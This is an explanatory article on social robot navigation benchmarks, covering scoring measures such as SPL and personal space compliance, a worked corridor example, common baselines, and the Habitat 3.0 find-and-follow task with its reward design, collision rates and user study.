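# Social navigation benchmarks: how robots are tested on sharing space with people

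## What social navigation is and how it is scored

Social navigation is the task of moving a robot to a goal, or alongside a person, without worsening the experience of the people nearby. It matters wherever robots and people share space, such as hospital corridors, shopping malls, airports, offices and homes. A social navigation benchmark is a standard test of this ability. It fixes the setting, the robot's task, the people around the robot (real people or simulated ones, called humanoids) and the scoring rules, so that researchers can compare methods under the same conditions.

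Scoring is the hard part, because a robot can complete its task while inconveniencing the people around it. For example, a delivery robot is driving down the middle of a corridor towards a door at the far end when a woman comes the other way. The robot neither slows nor turns, so she stands against the wall until it passes. It reaches the door on time. Researchers usually begin with the success rate, the share of test runs, or episodes, in which the robot completes its task. This episode counts as a success, and the robot could score 100% while treating everyone it met this way.

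*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) defines a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its own goals while adjusting its behaviour so that "the experience of agents around the robot is not degraded or is even enhanced". Francis and colleagues drew up the definition after a symposium of researchers in the field and kept the wording in the 2025 journal version. The corridor robot doesn't meet this definition because it reached its goal but degraded the experience of the people around it.

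It is difficult to test for that second half directly, because people seldom announce what they want and social norms mostly go unspoken. Francis and colleagues therefore split the definition into eight principles:

- Safety: the robot does not run into anyone's toes.
- Comfort: it does not cut people off or jitter as it moves.
- Legibility: it lets others work out where it is going, for instance by calling "corner" before a blind turn, as restaurant staff do.
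- Politeness: it says "excuse me" when a narrow hallway forces it close to someone.
- Social competency: it keeps to whichever side of the hallway local custom prescribes.
- Understanding other agents: it checks whether two people are in conversation before driving between them.
- Proactivity: at a lift door, where robot and person might each wait for the other, it proposes that the person go in.
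- Contextual appropriateness: a hospital robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor can be less polite than one delivering mail.

Unlike the other principles, context determines how much each of the others matters at a given moment. The principles also overlap. For example, a robot whose path is easy to understand is probably safer too.

Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, give a definition that fits the corridor case more closely. In it, a socially aware robot detects people and puts their safety first, keeps disturbance and confusion low, and shows where it intends to go. When its path conflicts with someone else's, it resolves the conflict in a social manner, if necessary by doing its own task less well. They add that most research leaves such conflicts aside, because resolving them requires understanding human intentions,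 which are hard to predict.

The same gap appears in a standard description of the corridor test, a "scenario card" from Francis and colleagues for a robot and a person who approach each other head-on in a space wide enough for both. The robot fails if it collides with the person or runs out of time, and the corridor robot did neither. The card also lists comfort, legibility and politeness as measures of quality, but someone still has to decide how to measure them.

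### Personal space

Most benchmarks start with distance and borrow their thresholds from proxemics, the study of the space people keep between one another. In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), the anthropologist Edward T. Hall based his distances partly on changes in the voice. He talked to a stationary colleague from various distances, and they noted each point at which Hall's voice shifted. That gave eight distances, which Hall later reduced to four zones. Intimate distance extends to 18 inches (about 0.45 m), where people can feel each other's warmth. Personal distance extends to 4 feet (1.2 m), roughly the limit at which one person can easily take hold of another. Social distance, the range of impersonal business, extends to 12 feet (3.6 m), and everything beyond is public distance.

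Robotics researchers now use these boundaries to score robots. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on training robot navigation, counts how many times the robot comes within 0.45 m of someone as a proxy for collision risk, and reports the share of time it spends within 1.2 m of someone.

Hall himself was more cautious about the numbers. His subjects were healthy middle-class adults, mostly from the north-eastern seaboard of the United States, and many worked in business or the professions. He called the zones a first approximation and warned that they did not represent even Americans in general. He also noted that noise or poor light brings people closer together. His zones describe distances between people, not between people and robots. *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation* (2022), a review of 177 papers by Gao and Huang, adds that a circle around a person takes no account of which way that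 person is facing or walking, so some researchers use ovals or lopsided shapes instead. A line at 0.45 m or 1.2 m is best read as a convention with some evidence behind it, since nobody has shown that a robot becomes unwelcome at exactly that distance.

### The shared measures

Eight measures recur across the benchmarks. In the formulas below, N is the number of episodes. Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, and Cᵢ is 1 if the robot and a person collide at least once in that episode. ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. dₜ is the distance from the robot to the nearest person at time step t, and δ is a distance the benchmark's designers choose. For time to collision, q is the person's position relative to the robot, w is their relative velocity, and R is the distance between their centres when they touch.

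| Measure | Formula | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (SR) | (1/N) Σ Sᵢ | higher |
| Success weighted by path length (SPL) | (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ) | higher |
| Time to goal | arrival time − start time | lower |
| Human collision rate | (1/N) Σ Cᵢ | lower |
| Minimum distance | smallest dₜ in the episode | higher |
| Personal space compliance (PSC) | steps with dₜ ≥ δ, divided by all steps | higher |
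| Time to collision | smallest τ ≥ 0 for which ‖q + τw‖ ≤ R | higher |
| Jerk | d³x/dt³, the rate of change of acceleration | lower |

Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced SPL in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* to measure both success and path efficiency with one number. The combined score is ambiguous, because a robot that takes the best possible route but succeeds only half the time has an SPL of 0.5, the same as a robot that always succeeds but travels twice as far as it needs to. SPL is also unaffected by anything that doesn't lengthen the path. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) gives pausing and turning on the spot as examples. *FLUX* notes that the shortest path is often unsafe around people, because it may run straight through someone.

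Time to goal can be misleading because a short episode can mean that the robot was quick or that it failed early. *Controllable Crowd Generation through World-Model Planning* (2026) notes this about average episode length. *SONG* (2026), a photorealistic simulated benchmark, avoids this by averaging completion time over successful episodes only.

The human collision rate counts episodes with at least one collision, so an episode with five collisions counts the same as an episode with one. Time to collision is how long the robot and the person would take to make contact if both kept their current velocity. When they approach head-on, it is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a gap of 3 m closing at 2 m/s gives 1.5 seconds. Researchers usually report the lowest value in the episode. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which a bus passenger feels when the driver brakes suddenly.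 High values go with abrupt motion.

PSC is the measure most likely to mislead a reader comparing papers, because its definition varies. The threshold δ is 0.5 m in some benchmarks and 1.0 m in others. Benchmarks generally count the steps at or beyond the threshold, so a higher score is better, but the table of recommended measures in Francis and colleagues describes space compliance as the share of the path *under* the threshold, which would make a lower score better.

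### The corridor, worked by hand

Take ten steps of the corridor encounter, each lasting half a second. The robot's goal lies 5 m straight ahead, and the robot covers 0.5 m per step. The woman starts 6 m away, walks towards it at the same pace, and during steps 4 and 5 moves 0.8 m to the side. The distances between their centres are then:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
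| Distance (m) | 5.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.04 | 1.28 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 2.15 | 3.10 | 4.08 |

The robot succeeded and took the shortest possible path, so SPL is 1 × 5/5 = 1.0. PSC is 0.9 with δ at 1.0 m, because nine of the ten steps comply, and 1.0 with δ at 0.5 m, because all ten do. *From Cognition to Precognition* (2024), which introduced one of the larger simulated benchmarks, gives the robot a radius of 0.25 m and each humanoid a radius of 0.3 m. Bodies of that size touch at 0.55 m, and these two never came closer than 0.8 m, so there was no collision.

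If the robot gives way instead, the woman walks straight on. The robot moves 0.8 m sideways during steps 4 and 5 and back during steps 9 and 10, keeping the same forward speed. Each of those four diagonal steps is √(0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.64 m long, so the whole path is 5.56 m and SPL falls to 5/5.56 = 0.90. Minimum distance, PSC, time to collision and time to goal are unchanged. Jerk is worse because the robot now changes its motion, which it did not do before.

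On all eight measures, the considerate robot either ties with the inconsiderate one or loses to it. The distance between the robot and the woman is the same whichever of them made room. Combining the measures doesn't fix this. *Learning to Navigate Socially Through Proactive Risk Perception* (2025) describes an entry to a robotics competition whose organisers ranked teams by 0.4 × SR + 0.3 × SPL + 0.3 × PSC, with PSC's distance threshold, δ, set at 0.5 m. Under that formula, the robot that drove the woman to the wall scores 1.00, and the robot that made room for her scores 0.97. Ranking the considerate robot higher requires either measuring who gave way, as *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) tries to do, or asking the woman about the encounter.

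### Hand-crafted, surveyed and learned measures

Francis and colleagues sort measures by where they come from. All eight in the table are hand-crafted, meaning that a researcher chose a formula and a computer applies it. They are easy to compute, and anyone with the same recording gets the same number. But as the corridor example shows, a formula for distance or smoothness may not capture what bothers people.

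Surveyed measures come from the people who met the robot, through questionnaires or sensors that pick up signs such as heart rate. In *VLM-Social-Nav* (2024), people who have met a robot head-on fill in a questionnaire on whether they agree that "The robot moved to avoid me" and "The robot obstructed my path". Francis and colleagues treat such ratings as the gold standard, but note that surveys are expensive, small ones give unstable results, frequent questions disturb the encounter being studied, and people who know robots well judge them differently from people who do not.

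Learned measures are meant as a compromise. Researchers collect human ratings of many robot movements and train a model to predict the rating of a new one. The model is as easy to run as a formula, but the ratings take a long time to gather. Francis and colleagues judged learned measures not yet ready for adoption because none of the existing ones scored a whole task.

Their guidelines call for standard hand-crafted measures in simulation first, to filter out bad methods before testing near people, and validated surveys once the robot is reliable enough. The results should include the spread as well as the average, because an average can hide a harmful episode that happens once in a hundred runs.

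There is good evidence for reporting more than the success rate, which can hide large differences in how robots behave around people. In *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026) trained the same neural network in two ways, once with no regard for personal space and once with a penalty for moving deeper into Hall's zones, and tested both versions in a simulated corridor with 15 humanoids. The success rates were nearly equal, at 72% and 74%. With the penalty, however, the average minimum distance rose from 0.16 m to 0.67 m, the lowest time to collision rose from 0.8 to 2.0 seconds, and the time spent within 0.45 m of a humanoid fell from 10.9% to 5.5%. Soualhi and colleagues computed these social measures over successful episodes only, because failed episodes are often short and distort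 the averages. The measures therefore exclude the roughly one run in four that ended in a collision.

A social measure on its own can mislead just as badly. In the competition results that *Learning to Navigate Socially Through Proactive Risk Perception* reproduces, the winning team had a PSC of 0.863 and hit a humanoid in 32% of episodes. The eleventh-place team had a slightly better PSC, 0.864, but hit one in 37%. The robots probably spent most of their steps far from anyone, so the few seconds around each extra collision hardly changed the average.

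Even a collision count depends on who is around the robot. Some participants in the symposium behind the guidelines had seen robots operate for a long time without hitting anyone on the development team, then collide with visitors. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the robot's way. Like the woman in the corridor, they were partly responsible for the lack of collisions.

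### The baselines

Benchmark designers also run a few known methods, called baselines, on the same episodes so that scores can be compared. The same half dozen baselines appear repeatedly. Singamaneni and colleagues group ways of generating a robot's motion into those that plan ahead, those that compute forces, and those that learn.

A\* (read "A-star") finds the shortest route across a map. It searches a graph of floor positions joined by possible moves, always extending the route with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance left. It does not account for people unless a programmer adds them as obstacles and runs the search again. A\* can also supply the shortest path needed to calculate SPL. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a benchmark set in the video game Minecraft, uses it this way.

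The dynamic window approach (DWA) chooses only the robot's next movement. It samples the forward and turning speeds the robot could physically reach in the next instant and picks the pair that best balances progress towards the goal against clearance from obstacles.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) plans further ahead than DWA. It simulates many randomly varied command sequences, scores each one, and averages them, giving more weight to the better-scoring ones. It then carries out the first command of the averaged sequence and repeats the process. Like DWA, it can run directly on laser scanner readings, and both treat a person like any other obstacle. Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, call such planners "socially blind".

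Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA) assumes that other agents also act to avoid collisions. For each neighbour, it works out which velocities would lead to a collision within a short time, and assigns half of the correction to the robot and half to the neighbour. The robot then takes the permitted velocity closest to the one that would carry it to its goal. The method works well only if the neighbour makes its half of the correction. ORCA also needs the position and velocity of every agent. In *From Cognition to Precognition*, the simulator provides exact values, which are privileged information because a real robot would have to estimate them from its sensors.

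In the social force model (SFM), which borrows from physics, an agent's acceleration is the sum of an attraction to its goal and repulsions from walls, objects and other nearby agents. Its inventors meant it for simulating crowds, and benchmark designers often use it or ORCA to move the humanoids as well as the robot. Like ORCA, it needs a separate system to track people when it controls a robot.

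In reinforcement learning from sensors to action, a neural network turns raw sensor readings directly into speeds, without a separate system. It improves by trial and error in a simulator, guided by a numerical reward. The trained network is the robot's policy, the rule that turns what it senses into movement. Vaglio and colleagues train their policy on a simulated laser scanner at ankle height, which detects a pedestrian as two small clusters of points that move forward alternately.

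The choice of reward matters a great deal with this method. Soualhi and colleagues, whose networks receive the positions of detected people instead of raw sensor readings, give 10 points for reaching the goal, subtract 10 for a collision, and at all other steps add the distance gained towards the goal. The plain version of their reward includes nothing else, so a policy could earn full marks even if it forced people against the wall. Vaglio and colleagues explicitly reward the robot for yielding, by stopping and waiting when someone is close.

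## Habitat 3.0: finding and following one person in an unseen home

A robot that helps around the house often has to find a person and stay near them, whereas the robot in the corridor example had to get past a woman to reach a door. If the household robot is told to follow Alex and help with the dishes, it has to search the rooms until it finds Alex, then stay close enough to help without getting in the way.

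*Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) made finding and following a person in an unseen home into a benchmark. Its simulator, developed at Meta, has robots and humanoids share virtual homes and includes two tasks. In the task it calls social navigation, a robot must find a humanoid and then follow it at a distance of 1 to 2 m. In social rearrangement, a robot and a humanoid tidy a house together. Earlier benchmarks had mainly tested whether robots could avoid people, whereas find-and-follow also requires the robot to stay near one. Researchers still use the task and its measures. *Robots Ask the Way* (2026), for example, extends the task to homes with several residents.

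### The home, the robot and the humanoid

The homes come from the *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)* (2024), a collection of 211 hand-designed virtual homes. Puig and colleagues used 59 of them: 37 for training, 12 for validation (checking progress during development) and 10 for testing. The robot never trains in the test homes, so it cannot have memorised their layouts. Each test home has 15 episodes, for a total of 150.

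The robots learn from only thirty-seven homes, but there is some evidence that the quality of training homes matters more than the quantity. Robots trained to look for objects in 122 of the dataset's homes did better than robots trained in about a hundred times as many computer-generated ones. Both groups did badly when tested in a more realistic set of scenes, with success rates of 19.2% and 12.5% respectively. A robot that copes with unseen homes from one collection may therefore still struggle in a real home.

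The robot is a simulated Spot, a four-legged machine from Boston Dynamics with an arm on its back. It has three sources of information in the standard set-up:

- A depth camera on the arm measures the distance to whatever is in front of it, across a 55° field of view.
- A humanoid detector reports whether the humanoid is in the picture, as a plain yes or no.
- The "humanoid GPS" gives the distance and direction to the humanoid at every step, even when it is several rooms away.

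The robot has no map, but the humanoid GPS gives it a lot of privileged information. Scofano, Sampieri and colleagues later trained a robot on the same task, and their paper *Following the Human Thread in Social Navigation* (2024) calls the GPS "highly impractical" in real environments. It would work only if the person carried a tracker.

The humanoid walks by the shortest path to one random point in the home after another, turning on the spot at each bend before it moves forward. It ignores the robot and, as Scofano and colleagues point out, will walk straight into it if the robot is in the way, so the robot has to do all of the avoiding. Both have a top speed of 2.5 m/s, which for a person is closer to a jog than a walk.

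An episode starts with the robot and the humanoid at least 5 m apart and ends after 1,500 steps, or as soon as they collide. The starting positions and humanoid routes are the same for every method. Puig and colleagues do not give the length of a step in seconds, but the training command that Scofano and colleagues released with their code sets 120 control updates per second and four updates per step. That would make a step one-thirtieth of a second and a full episode 50 seconds.

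### Scoring the search and the following

The robot counts as having found the humanoid once it is 1 to 2 m away from the humanoid and facing it. It counts as following for as long as both conditions hold.

The distance band includes both sides of Hall's 1.2 m boundary between personal and social distance. A robot that follows someone at 1.1 m for the whole episode gets the same full score as one that stays at 1.9 m, although the person might feel quite differently about the two.

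To count as facing the humanoid, the robot must point less than 60° to either side of it. The test takes the robot's forward direction and the direction to the humanoid as unit vectors and requires their dot product, which is the cosine of the angle between them, to exceed 0.5. The robot's depth camera covers only 27.5° to either side, so the robot can count as facing a humanoid outside its camera's view. The released code can also check that the humanoid is in the picture, but AI Habitat's documentation of the *SocialNavStatsMeasurementConfig class* lists that check as off by default.

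Finding success, S, is 1 if the robot finds the humanoid before the episode ends and 0 otherwise. To judge how quickly the robot found the humanoid, Puig and colleagues compare it with an oracle, an imaginary robot that is given a map of the home and the humanoid's entire future route. The oracle heads for the earliest point on the route that it can reach before the humanoid does.

Suppose the humanoid will be in the kitchen at step 150 and in the hall at step 200. The robot needs 180 steps to reach the kitchen, so it would miss the humanoid there, but it can reach the hall in 190 steps, in time to meet the humanoid. If no earlier point on the route works, the shortest possible search, l, is 200 steps. In practice, a path planner makes this comparison at evenly spaced points along the humanoid's route.

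With p for the number of steps the robot took to find the humanoid, the measure of search efficiency is finding success weighted by path steps:

SPS = S · l / max(l, p)

This is SPL with steps in place of metres, so unlike SPL it falls when a robot stops or spins on the spot.

The following rate compares the time the robot spent following with the most that the oracle could have managed. If E is the maximum episode length and w is the number of steps spent following, then:

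F = w / max(E − l, w)

The oracle finds the humanoid at step l and follows it for the remaining E − l steps. The formula takes a maximum for the unusual case in which the robot follows for more steps than the oracle. This can happen because the oracle has to reach the humanoid's exact position, while the robot only has to come within 2 m.

The fourth measure is the human collision rate (CR).

These measures are less independent than they look. Take an episode with E = 1,500 and l = 200 in which the robot finds the humanoid at step 320. SPS is 200/320 = 0.625, and the oracle could have followed for 1,300 steps. The following rate then depends on what happens next:

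| After step 320, the robot | S | SPS | w | F | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| follows perfectly to the end | 1 | 0.625 | 1,180 | 0.91 | no |
| follows perfectly, then collides at step 900 | 1 | 0.625 | 580 | 0.45 | yes |
| never collides, but is in position only about half the time | 1 | 0.625 | 580 | 0.45 | no |

The robot followed flawlessly until the collision, which halves its following rate because the remaining 600 steps count as not following. An F of 0.45 could therefore come from a robot that runs into people or from one that keeps losing them. Neither failure affects S or SPS, which depend only on the search.

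The averages should be read with the same care. If a robot matched the oracle's search, never lost the humanoid, and collided at a random moment of the following phase in half of its episodes, its average F would be 0.75. A much lower average means that the robot also strays from the humanoid or tends to collide early.

The collision rate depends on how long the robot spends near the humanoid, so a robot that never finds the humanoid will rarely hit it. Scofano and colleagues saw this with their own robot, which found the humanoid more often and followed it for longer than the robot it was meant to improve on, but also had more collisions. When they ended each test after 400 steps of following, its collision rate dropped from 57% to 39%, about the same as the other robot's.

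### What the reward pays for

Puig and colleagues trained their main baseline by reinforcement learning from sensors to action, using a neural network with a memory. They trained it three times from different random starts, for about 200 million steps or four days each time, and averaged the results. At every step the policy receives this reward:

r = 10 · success + distance term + 3 · facing term − 0.1

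| Part of the reward | Amount | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Distance: too close | metres gained since the last step | 1 m or less from the humanoid |
| Distance: in the band | 2 | between 1 and 2 m |
| Distance: too far | metres closed since the last step | more than 2 m |
| Facing | 3 × cosine of the angle between the robot's heading and the humanoid | 3 m or less |
| Time | −0.1 | every step |
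| Success | 10 | after at least 400 steps of following |

Distances here run along the floor and around walls, so a humanoid on the other side of a partition counts as far away.

If a step lasts a thirtieth of a second, a searching robot at top speed can get about 0.08 m closer to the humanoid per step. It receives about 0.08 for this, less than the time penalty of 0.1, so its net reward per step stays negative until it gets near the humanoid. During the search, the reward corresponds roughly to SPS, since both favour finding the humanoid quickly.

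Nearly all the reward comes from following. A robot that is in the band and points straight at the humanoid earns 2 + 3 − 0.1 = 4.9 per step. Over 400 steps that comes to 1,960, which makes the success bonus of 10 negligible. The reward is thus close to a running count of w, the number the following rate depends on. A high F for the trained policy therefore shows that the training worked and carried over to new homes. It is weaker evidence of any broader social ability, because F measures almost exactly what the robot was rewarded for doing.

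The match is poorer outside the band. A robot standing 0.8 m from the humanoid and facing it squarely earns 2.9 per step, the same as at 2.5 m, because the facing term still applies closer than 1 m. Crowding someone therefore scores no worse than staying slightly too far back, both in the reward and in F, which counts both as steps not spent following.

The reward formula has no term for collisions, but a collision ends the training episode, so the robot loses any reward it would have earned in the remaining steps. That loss can be large, since each step is worth up to 4.9, and it discourages contact. Its size depends on how much following was still to come, not on how hard the robot hit or who was at fault.

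The released software can also penalize the robot based on the number of collisions, according to AI Habitat's documentation of *SocialNavReward*. Scofano and colleagues' training command sets collision penalties of 0.01 and 5. Even the larger penalty is only about equal to the reward for one step of ideal following.

### Half of the episodes end in a collision

Puig and colleagues compared the learned policy with a "heuristic expert", a hand-written program that has a map of the home. The program takes the shortest path to the humanoid's current position when it is more than 1.5 m away, and backs away when it is closer.

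Habitat 3.0 also reports results for the learned policy retrained with one sensor missing or replaced. The last column of the table, which is not one of the paper's measures, divides the collision rate by the following rate to roughly correct for how much time each robot spent following. A value of 1 means about one collision for every full episode's worth of ideal following.

| Robot | S | SPS | F | CR | CR ÷ F |
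|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic expert, with map | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Learned policy, all sensors | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 1.2 |
| Learned, no humanoid GPS | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 1.7 |
| Learned, no humanoid detector | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 1.7 |
| Learned, no arm depth camera | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 3.7 |
| Learned, colour camera instead of depth | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 1.4 |

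Finding the humanoid is close to solved when the robot receives the humanoid's position. The heuristic expert always succeeds, and its SPS of 0.97 is nearly as good as the oracle's even though it doesn't know where the humanoid will go next. Knowing that evidently saves little time in these homes. A map probably saves more, since the learned policy receives the same position but has no map, and its SPS is 0.65.

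The collisions are much more worrying. Both robots hit the humanoid in about half of their episodes, almost always after finding it. The learned policy found the humanoid in 97% of episodes, so at least 48 of its 51 collisions per hundred episodes happened after it had done so. If an episode lasts at most 50 seconds, that is more than one collision per minute of following, which would make the robot unacceptable in a home despite its high finding success.

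The collisions are partly due to how the humanoid moves, since it walks fast and never gives way. The heuristic expert starts to retreat when the humanoid is 1.5 m away, but if they approach each other head-on at top speed, they close that distance at 5 m/s, in 0.3 seconds. Scofano and colleagues tested how much the humanoid's behavior matters by giving it ORCA, the collision avoidance rule described earlier, while leaving their robot unchanged. The robot's collision rate fell from 57% to 37%, a drop of about a third, because the humanoid now stepped aside.

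Puig and colleagues describe the learned policy's collision rate as similar to the expert's. With 150 test episodes, a rate near one half has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the difference between 0.52 and 0.51 is within sampling error.

The robot without humanoid GPS is the most informative variant because its inputs come closest to what a real robot would have. Its success rate at finding the humanoid falls from 97% to 76%, and its search efficiency roughly halves. Puig and colleagues saw it search either by wandering at random or by turning on the spot until its detector picked up a humanoid. Whenever the humanoid walked into another room, the robot lost track of it and had to start searching again.

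This variant also has the lowest collision rate in the table, 48%, but that figure is misleading on its own because the variant spent less time near the humanoid. In the last column, which is adjusted for this, it does worse than the robot with all its sensors.

The other sensors matter mainly after the search is over. Without the detector, the robot finds the humanoid just as well but follows less and collides more. Puig and colleagues explain that the humanoid GPS gives a straight-line distance, so the robot cannot distinguish a humanoid standing in front of it from one behind a wall. Without the depth camera, the robot has little information about where the free space is, follows for less than half as long, and collides in 71% of episodes. A colour camera makes up most of that loss, so the robot seems to need some view of its surroundings more than exact depths.

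### Does the robot give way?

Puig and colleagues report that the learned robot also makes room for the humanoid it follows. In their example episodes, it backs up to let the humanoid pass or turns aside with something like a three-point turn. AI Habitat presents this as a main result on the project's website, *Habitat 3.0*, and says that the training produces "collaborative behaviors such as yielding space to the humanoid, ensuring their unobstructed movement".

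Yielding matters here because the corridor robot failed to do it and this robot is not directly rewarded for it. But none of the four main measures (S, SPS, F and CR) records yielding. A robot that backs out of a doorway for the humanoid can score the same on all four as one that happens never to be in the doorway.

An appendix includes a "backup-yield rate", which measures how often the robot moved backwards within 1.5 m of the humanoid, or slowed to below 0.1 m/s, to avoid a collision. The rate is 0.19 for the learned policy, 0.24 for the heuristic expert and between 0.13 and 0.17 for the variants with a sensor missing or replaced. Puig and colleagues conclude from the similar figures that the policies learn avoidance through training.

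That seems fair for avoidance, but the measure cannot show whether a robot is courteous. The heuristic expert scores highest, yet it just reverses whenever the humanoid comes within 1.5 m, whether or not the humanoid is trying to get past. A high rate might be a bad sign, since a robot that keeps driving up too close will have to back off more often. The measure also doesn't record whether the humanoid's way was clear afterwards. Testing for courtesy would require a measure of who changed course for whom, such as the one proposed in *Responsibility and Engagement*.

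The reward suggests a simpler explanation for the behaviour. When the humanoid walks towards the robot, a collision would end the episode and any chance of further reward. The robot could avoid this by turning round and driving off, but it would lose the 3 points per step for facing the humanoid. Reversing keeps those points and restores the distance, which is probably why the robot does it, rather than out of politeness. A person in the doorway might not care about the reason, as long as the robot moved. But the robot would have no reason to make room for someone it was only inconveniencing, and "unobstructed movement" is hard to reconcile with a collision in half of all episodes.

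The best evidence that backing up does something useful comes from the rearrangement task, in which a robot and a humanoid carry two objects to their proper places. There the robot chooses among ready-made skills, such as fetching an object, and can also make four simple moves: forward, back, left turn and right turn. Its yielding has some help from the designers, because the software interrupts whatever skill is running when the robot comes within 1.5 m of the humanoid and makes the policy choose again. Puig and colleagues trained one version of this robot without the four simple moves and tested both versions with a range of humanoids, most of which neither had trained with:

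| Robot | Success rate | Efficiency | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With simple moves | 72% | 102% | 17% |
| Without simple moves | 77% | 112% | 33% |

Efficiency here is the number of steps the humanoid would need alone divided by the number the pair needed together, so 200% would mean the pair finished in half the time. The robot that could not back away did better at the task because it spent no time making room, but it collided about twice as often. The results varied widely between partners, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the same pattern appeared with the partners from training, where collisions rose from 12% to 32%. Puig and colleagues judged the faster robot less suitable on safety grounds. Ranking by success rate or efficiency would have put it first, just as the competition formula gave a higher score to the robot that drove the woman to the wall.

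### The study with 30 participants

Habitat 3.0 also lets a person control the humanoid with a keyboard and mouse or a virtual reality headset. Puig and colleagues used this to test robots with 30 participants, but only on the rearrangement task, so the robots never had to find or follow a participant.

After a short practice with keyboard and mouse, each participant tidied a virtual home ten times alone and ten times with each of two robots. One robot had trained with a single partner policy that learned alongside it. The other had trained with three scripted partners, which differed in whether they moved one object, the other, or both. The order of the conditions varied between participants because people get faster with practice.

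| Condition | Steps to finish | Efficiency | Share of objects moved by robot | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1,253 | 100% | – | – |
| Robot trained with one partner | 937 | 134% | 36% | 12% |
| Robot trained with three partners | 1,015 | 123% | 44% | 13% |

Both robots saved participants a statistically significant amount of time compared with working alone. The difference between the two robots was not statistically significant (p = 0.053).

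Puig and colleagues also conclude that tests with simulated humanoids can indicate how robots will rank with real people, which matters for every simulated benchmark. With both humanoids and people, the robot trained with one partner was more efficient, while the robot trained with three moved a larger share of the objects. But two robots can be ranked in only two ways, so the rankings are quite likely to agree by luck. The difference in efficiency was also small in the automated tests, at 106% against 102%, and efficiency varied far more between partners than between the two robots.

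The collision rate is the measure closest to social navigation. With humanoids, the robot trained with one partner collided in 25% of episodes and the other robot in 17%, but this difference practically disappeared with people.

The more useful finding is that the participants adapted to the robots. The two robots completed 51% and 72% of their episodes with unfamiliar humanoids, but every episode with people. Puig and colleagues observed that participants worked out what the robot was trying to do and changed their plans, or moved aside to let it pass. They accept that their humanoids do not capture this behaviour well.

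For find-and-follow, this suggests that the collision rate with a real resident would be lower than the benchmark's 51%, because residents would try to protect themselves and the humanoid does not. Some of that improvement would come from people making room for the robot, as the woman in the corridor did. The study doesn't show how they would feel about this, because it recorded steps, objects and collisions and reports no ratings of comfort. The participants also met the robot on a screen, where it is much easier to tolerate a robot coming too close than it would be in a kitchen.

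## Habitat 3.0c: finding one resident among several

In Habitat 3.0, the humanoid GPS gave Alex's position to the robot at every step. Later work on the task focuses on robots that lack this GPS and have to search with a depth camera and a humanoid detector.

Comparisons between papers are therefore easy to misread. Recent tables list a "Habitat 3.0 baseline" that finds the humanoid in 76% of episodes. This baseline is the variant Puig and colleagues trained without humanoid GPS, not a failed attempt to reproduce the 97% they reported with GPS.

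### Inferring the humanoid's movement

Social Dynamics Adaptation (SDA), the method that Scofano and colleagues developed, uses privileged information in training and then learns to do without it.

In stage 1, the simulator supplies the humanoid's positions over the last 20 steps, or about 0.8 seconds. A small network compresses them into a list of 128 numbers, z, which the policy receives along with its sensor readings and previous action. Both networks train on the same reward, so z comes to encode whatever aspects of the humanoid's movement help the robot increase it.

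In stage 2, Scofano and colleagues freeze the policy and train another network, the adapter, to estimate the list z from the robot's last 20 steps of sensor readings and actions. Training minimises the squared difference ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is the adapter's estimate. In the test, ẑ replaces z, so the robot no longer needs the humanoid's true positions. This can work because the robot's history contains evidence of how the humanoid is moving. If the detector has just found a humanoid at the left edge of the picture and the robot has been turning left to keep up, the humanoid is probably still moving left.

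The table groups the robots by the privileged information they had during the test. S is finding success, SPS is search efficiency, F is the following rate and CR is the human collision rate, all defined as in Habitat 3.0.

| Robot | Privileged information | S | SPS | F | CR | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned baseline | humanoid GPS | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| SDA, stage 1 | humanoid's recent positions | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
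| Learned baseline | none | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| SDA, stage 2 | none | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Episode success (ES) is the share of episodes in which the robot finds the humanoid and then follows it for at least 400 steps, or roughly 15 seconds. The episode doesn't stop at that point, so a robot can follow for 400 steps, hit the humanoid and still count as successful. For the baseline with humanoid GPS, ES and the collision rate (CR) add up to 1.06, so at least 6% of its episodes were both successes and collisions. For SDA in stage 1, at least 11% were.

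Only the last two rows are directly comparable. SDA is clearly better at finding the humanoid, but its episode success rate is only three points higher than the baseline's 0.40. The appendix gives the baseline's score as 0.42, which would reduce the difference to one point. Scofano and colleagues attribute the small gain to extra collisions from following the humanoid for longer, an average of 390 steps for SDA and 218 for the baseline.

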